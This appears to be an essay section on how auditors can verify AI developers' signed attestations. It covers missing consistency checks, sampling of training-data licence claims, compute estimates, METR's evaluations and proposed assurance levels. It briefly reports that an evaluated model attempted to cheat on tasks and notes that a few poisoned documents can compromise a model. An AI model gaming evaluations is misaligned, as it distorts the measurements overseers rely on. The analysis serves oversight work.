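If all nine steps succeed, the auditor knows that the Lab made these statements and that they are consistent with each other, but not whether they are true, because a provider that lied consistently would also pass.

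### Comparisons missing from the nine steps

A provider or an intruder can also pass with an inconsistent set of lies, because the March version omits several comparisons:

- The auditor never compares the inference key with the one in the deployment attestation. An intruder who has added a key to the provider's key set file can therefore copy in the details of a real deployment and pass this longer check too.
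- The auditor never compares the weight hash in the deployment attestation with the one in the weights attestation. A provider could run a cheap model, give its true hash in the answer and the deployment attestation, and refer to the expensive model's weights attestation.
- If the server runs a quantised copy, the deployment attestation may refer to the quantisation attestation, and the procedure has no step for checking one.
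- No step covers the statement from the server's chip.
- No step compares the dates. In Sharif's examples, the answer has a timestamp from 31 March 2024, two years before the deployment attestation of 31 March 2026. This is surely a slip in invented data. But an auditor of old answers has to relax the draft's five-minute limit, and would then have no step that catches it.

For a model that isn't quantised, the auditor should therefore require all of the following:

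```
key that verifies the answer = key in the deployment attestation

weight hash in the answer    = weight hash in the deployment attestation
                             = weight hash in the weights attestation

training data date ≤ weights date ≤ deployment date ≤ answer date
```

Even an honest provider could fail the comparison of weight hashes. In the draft's examples, the weights attestation uses the root of a Merkle tree over the layers, while the deployment attestation uses a SHA-256 hash of the deployed weights. The two values would differ even for identical weights, so a provider needs to use the same method for both attestations.

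An answer also depends on more than the weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn of "configuration drift", in which a company changes the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), a content filter or the model's access to tools. The system then behaves differently with the same weights. Sharif promises in the abstract to tie each answer to its "deployment configuration", but the deployment attestation has no field for any of these settings. If a new system prompt caused the law firm's bad answer, every signature would still be valid, and the auditor would have to ask the Lab what the prompt had been.

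### False statements that one party could make alone

Each party to the signatures could deceive the auditor without anyone else's help, though about different things.

| Party | False statement it could make alone | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | "We trained this model on these documents and no others" | A whistleblower, the training logs, or a model that recites a book missing from the list |
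| Certificate authority | "This key belongs to Example Lab" | The Lab, if it sees a signature it didn't make |
| Identity provider | "Example Lab's release manager has just logged in" | An entry in the public log that matches no planned release |
| Log operator | "This is the complete log" | Witnesses, or two auditors who compare their copies |
| Chip maker | "A genuine chip is running this program" | A conflicting report from another maker's chip, or an inspection of the server |
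| Distributor | "This is the developer's latest release" | The developer's own signed and dated list of releases |

The Lab is the victim of most of these lies, so it has good reason to help the auditor expose them. It has no such reason in the first row, where the auditor needs evidence that the Lab may prefer to keep private. An auditor with limited time should spend most of it on that row.

### Testing the list of documents

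Since an inclusion proof can't show that a document is absent or that the Lab trained only on the list, the auditor has to look for signs of missing documents by comparing the list with the Lab's other figures. Sharif's example has 15 million documents and 1.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

```
1,200,000,000,000 tokens / 15,000,000 documents = 80,000 tokens per document
```

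That is about 60,000 words, the length of a short novel. If the auditor looked at a random sample and found an average of 1,000 tokens, the whole list would contain about 15 billion tokens, or 1.25% of the stated total. The Lab would then have to explain where the rest came from.

Computing records allow a similar test. A common rule of thumb for models that use all their parameters on every token is

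```
training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens
                    = 6 × 1.8 trillion × 1.2 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10^25
```

If the data centre's records show twice as many operations, the Lab may have gone through the data twice, or it may have trained on something that isn't on the list. But the Lab also keeps those records. Brundage and colleagues say that tracking computing use reliably is technically hard, and that auditors doing less intensive audits will probably have to take such figures on trust.

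The date when the Lab signed the list also matters. In the draft's examples, the developer signs the training data only five days before the weights. Large training runs usually take weeks or months, so a real developer with those dates would probably have signed the list after training began, when it already knew which documents might embarrass it. It would be better if the training software hashed each batch of data as it was read and regularly sent the latest hash to an outside log. An auditor would still have to examine that software, because the Lab would write it.

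### Sampling 300 documents

Random sampling works well for testing claims about the documents that are on the list. Suppose 1% of the licence claims are false and the auditor checks 300 documents:

```
chance that all 300 claims are true       = 0.99^300     ≈ 5%
chance of finding at least one false one  = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%
```

A single false claim disproves the draft's field "all_licensed": true. If the auditor finds none, they can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the claims are false. Among 15 million documents, almost 150,000 claims could still be false.

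The number of documents the auditor needs to sample depends on how rare the problem is and barely on the size of the corpus. If 0.1% of the claims are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 documents for the same 95% chance of finding one. Sampling is nearly useless for finding the 250 poisoned documents that can be enough to compromise a model. A sample of 300 has a 0.5% chance of including one of them, and the auditor would need about 180,000 documents to reach 95%.

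The calculation assumes that the auditor chooses the sample. After the Lab has signed the root, the auditor should pick random positions on the list and have the Lab supply the document at each one with its inclusion proof. The proof depends on the position, so the Lab can't substitute a more presentable document. If the Lab fails to produce a document, the auditor should count the licence claim for that document as false. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions whenever a company refuses access without a good reason, and cite auditing standards as precedent.

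The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a false claim. A web page may display a Creative Commons licence that somebody added without owning the text. If the auditor recognises only half of the false claims, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 78%.

A dishonest Lab could make the false claims harder to find by padding the list with short, properly licensed pages. Adding 135 million of these to the original 15 million documents would cut the share of false claims from 1% to 0.1%, and a sample of 300 would include one only 26% of the time. To counter this, the auditor can pick random tokens and check the documents that contain them. Long documents are then picked more often, and short filler has little effect on the sample. The draft records only the total number of tokens, so the Lab would also have to sign each document's length.

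### Evidence that relies less on the developer's word

A signed statement is stronger evidence if the Lab had to make it before it knew what the auditor would ask. Suppose the Lab put its training-data root in a public log in January, an author sued in April and the auditor arrived in June. The Lab can no longer drop the author's book from the list. It could have left the book off in January, but it would have had to foresee the lawsuit. If independent witnesses have confirmed the log, its operator also can't easily show the auditor a different version from the one others see.

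The auditor should recompute the hash of the weights with their own software, and read the weights from the machines that serve customers, not from a folder the Lab prepared for the visit. The model in Sharif's example has 1.8 trillion parameters, which take up 3.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Spoczynski and Melara report that an ordinary processor takes several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes, so hashing the whole model would take a few hours.

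The Lab could change the weights after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues suggest developing a statistical signature of the model, which identifies it by its behaviour and involves no key. The auditor could, for example, send the same prompts to the audited weights and to the public service, and test whether the answers differ by more than chance. They could repeat this for months from an ordinary customer account. This test gives weaker evidence than a matching hash, and a provider that recognised the prompts could send them to the audited model, but it checks the service that customers use.

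An auditor can also re-derive an artefact and rely on that result instead of the signer's word. Auditors can repeat the conversion that produced a quantised copy, as Liu and Tsai did, or rerun some of the company's safety tests, but they can hardly ever repeat the original training run.

Missing records are harder to deal with than altered ones. Kainan and Hershman point out that an edited record fails verification, but signing doesn't prevent anyone from deleting a record. The serial numbers in Sharif's signed answers could help, because an auditor who has answer 847,293 can ask for 847,292. However, the draft doesn't require a provider to number its answers consecutively, so a gap may be innocent. Two different answers with the same number from the same deployment would be much harder to explain.

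An auditor can summarise this evidence using a rule from Laurie and colleagues, whose format for transparency claims gives a system the overall grade of its weakest part. By the same rule, if a chain of attestations ends in a list of documents that nobody outside the Lab has tested, the auditor should report that the claim about training data rests on the Lab's word, however strong the other links are.

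### How much auditors rely on developers today

Financial auditors have to decide how far to rely on evidence from the company they are auditing. Under ISA 580, an international auditing standard, they must get written statements from management, but those statements are not sufficient evidence on their own. In the United States, auditors of listed companies must test whether information the company produced is accurate and complete. A digital signature does little to make a statement sufficient evidence or to show that information is accurate and complete. Example Lab's signed training-data attestation is still a written statement from management, although the Lab can't alter it or easily disown it.

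The most detailed proposal for AI comes from Brundage and colleagues, whose lead author works at AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | How far the auditor relies on the company | Cryptographic evidence | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Takes most of its statements at face value | None | $300,000 to $600,000 |
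| AAL-2 | Relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes that the areas sampled are typical | None | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Can examine everything, but assumes that the monitoring works | Records of training and computing use | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Assumes that the company may be trying to deceive | Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation | Several million dollars a year |

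Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible but might become so in 2027 if companies and funders invested soon. AAL-1 includes "attestations about training processes", but these are written assurances, not digital signatures.

I think signatures are most useful to an auditor who already has deep access and wants to rule out tampering. Without that access, they mainly help the auditor prove later what the company said.

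No published audit of a frontier developer seems to have relied on signed attestations. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, has published some of the most detailed outside evaluations. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided, which was a guide to setting up the tests, answers to a questionnaire, and access to the model over the internet, including its raw reasoning and a version without safeguards. The report doesn't mention a hash of the weights or any signed statement about them. A reader therefore has to trust OpenAI that it later released the same model METR tested.

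When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). If OpenAI had signed and logged those answers before the tests, METR would have had a firmer record of them but no more reason to believe them.

Auditors who rely on a company's information can still disagree with the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used non-public information from Anthropic and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

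When a developer publishes a model's weights, an evaluator can hash the files and state exactly which model they tested, without relying on the developer. Three of the 15 model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* had no company involvement, and all three were of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors that the companies selected.

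Pilots with protected hardware, such as the one Google announced in August 2026, come closest to providing cryptographic evidence in an evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used secure enclaves on NVIDIA chips, but only with small, non-production models.

New laws will increase the demand for audits. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify it. Illinois will go further and require an independent third party to audit large frontier developers every year. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work*, these audits start in 2028 and test whether a developer has followed its own published safety framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Signed and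 timestamped records suit this kind of audit. If the Lab logs a hash of each version of its framework, it can't soften a rule after breaking it and claim the softer version applied all along.

### The auditor's own signature and key

A developer could publish an edited version of an auditor's report, so the auditor should sign a statement that lists the hashes of everything they examined and describes their methods.

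METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why the signed statement should include the evaluation methods. METR estimates how long a human would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable. A statement that gave only one of them would badly mislead an auditor, even though its signature would be valid.

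The statement should also list what the auditor asked for and didn't get. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* proposes a similar record for engineering decisions, which lists the claims that a reviewer accepted, rejected or found out of date. The statement should expire, too. Laurie and colleagues require an end date on every transparency claim and tell verifiers to reject the claim after that date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse as soon as an important assumption behind them fails. Software can easily check an end date, but somebody has to notice that an assumption has failed and revoke the statement.

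There seems to be no published rule on who should hold an auditor's signing key. The audit firm should hold it in its own hardware and never sign through the Lab's systems, where the Lab could change the findings before they were signed. The lead auditor and a colleague who did not work on the audit should both approve each signature. Similarly, accounting firms already have a second partner review their audits of listed companies.

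As with any evaluator's key, the issuer has to be independent of the Lab. A state register could do part of the issuer's job. California's new AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The state could publish each auditor's public key next to the auditor's name, so anyone checking a report could see who signed it and whether the signer was allowed to. If relying parties also required a certificate from a CA, neither the state nor the CA could create a false auditor alone.

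Holding the signing key gives an auditor little independence if a contract lets the developer decide what the auditor may publish. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions and that both sides understood it to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public material, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

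An outside auditor could sign the draft report before the developer sees it and put only its hash in a public log. The hash reveals nothing about the contents. If the developer later demanded a softer conclusion, the auditor could show a regulator or a court the original draft, and the log would prove that it existed before the developer's review.
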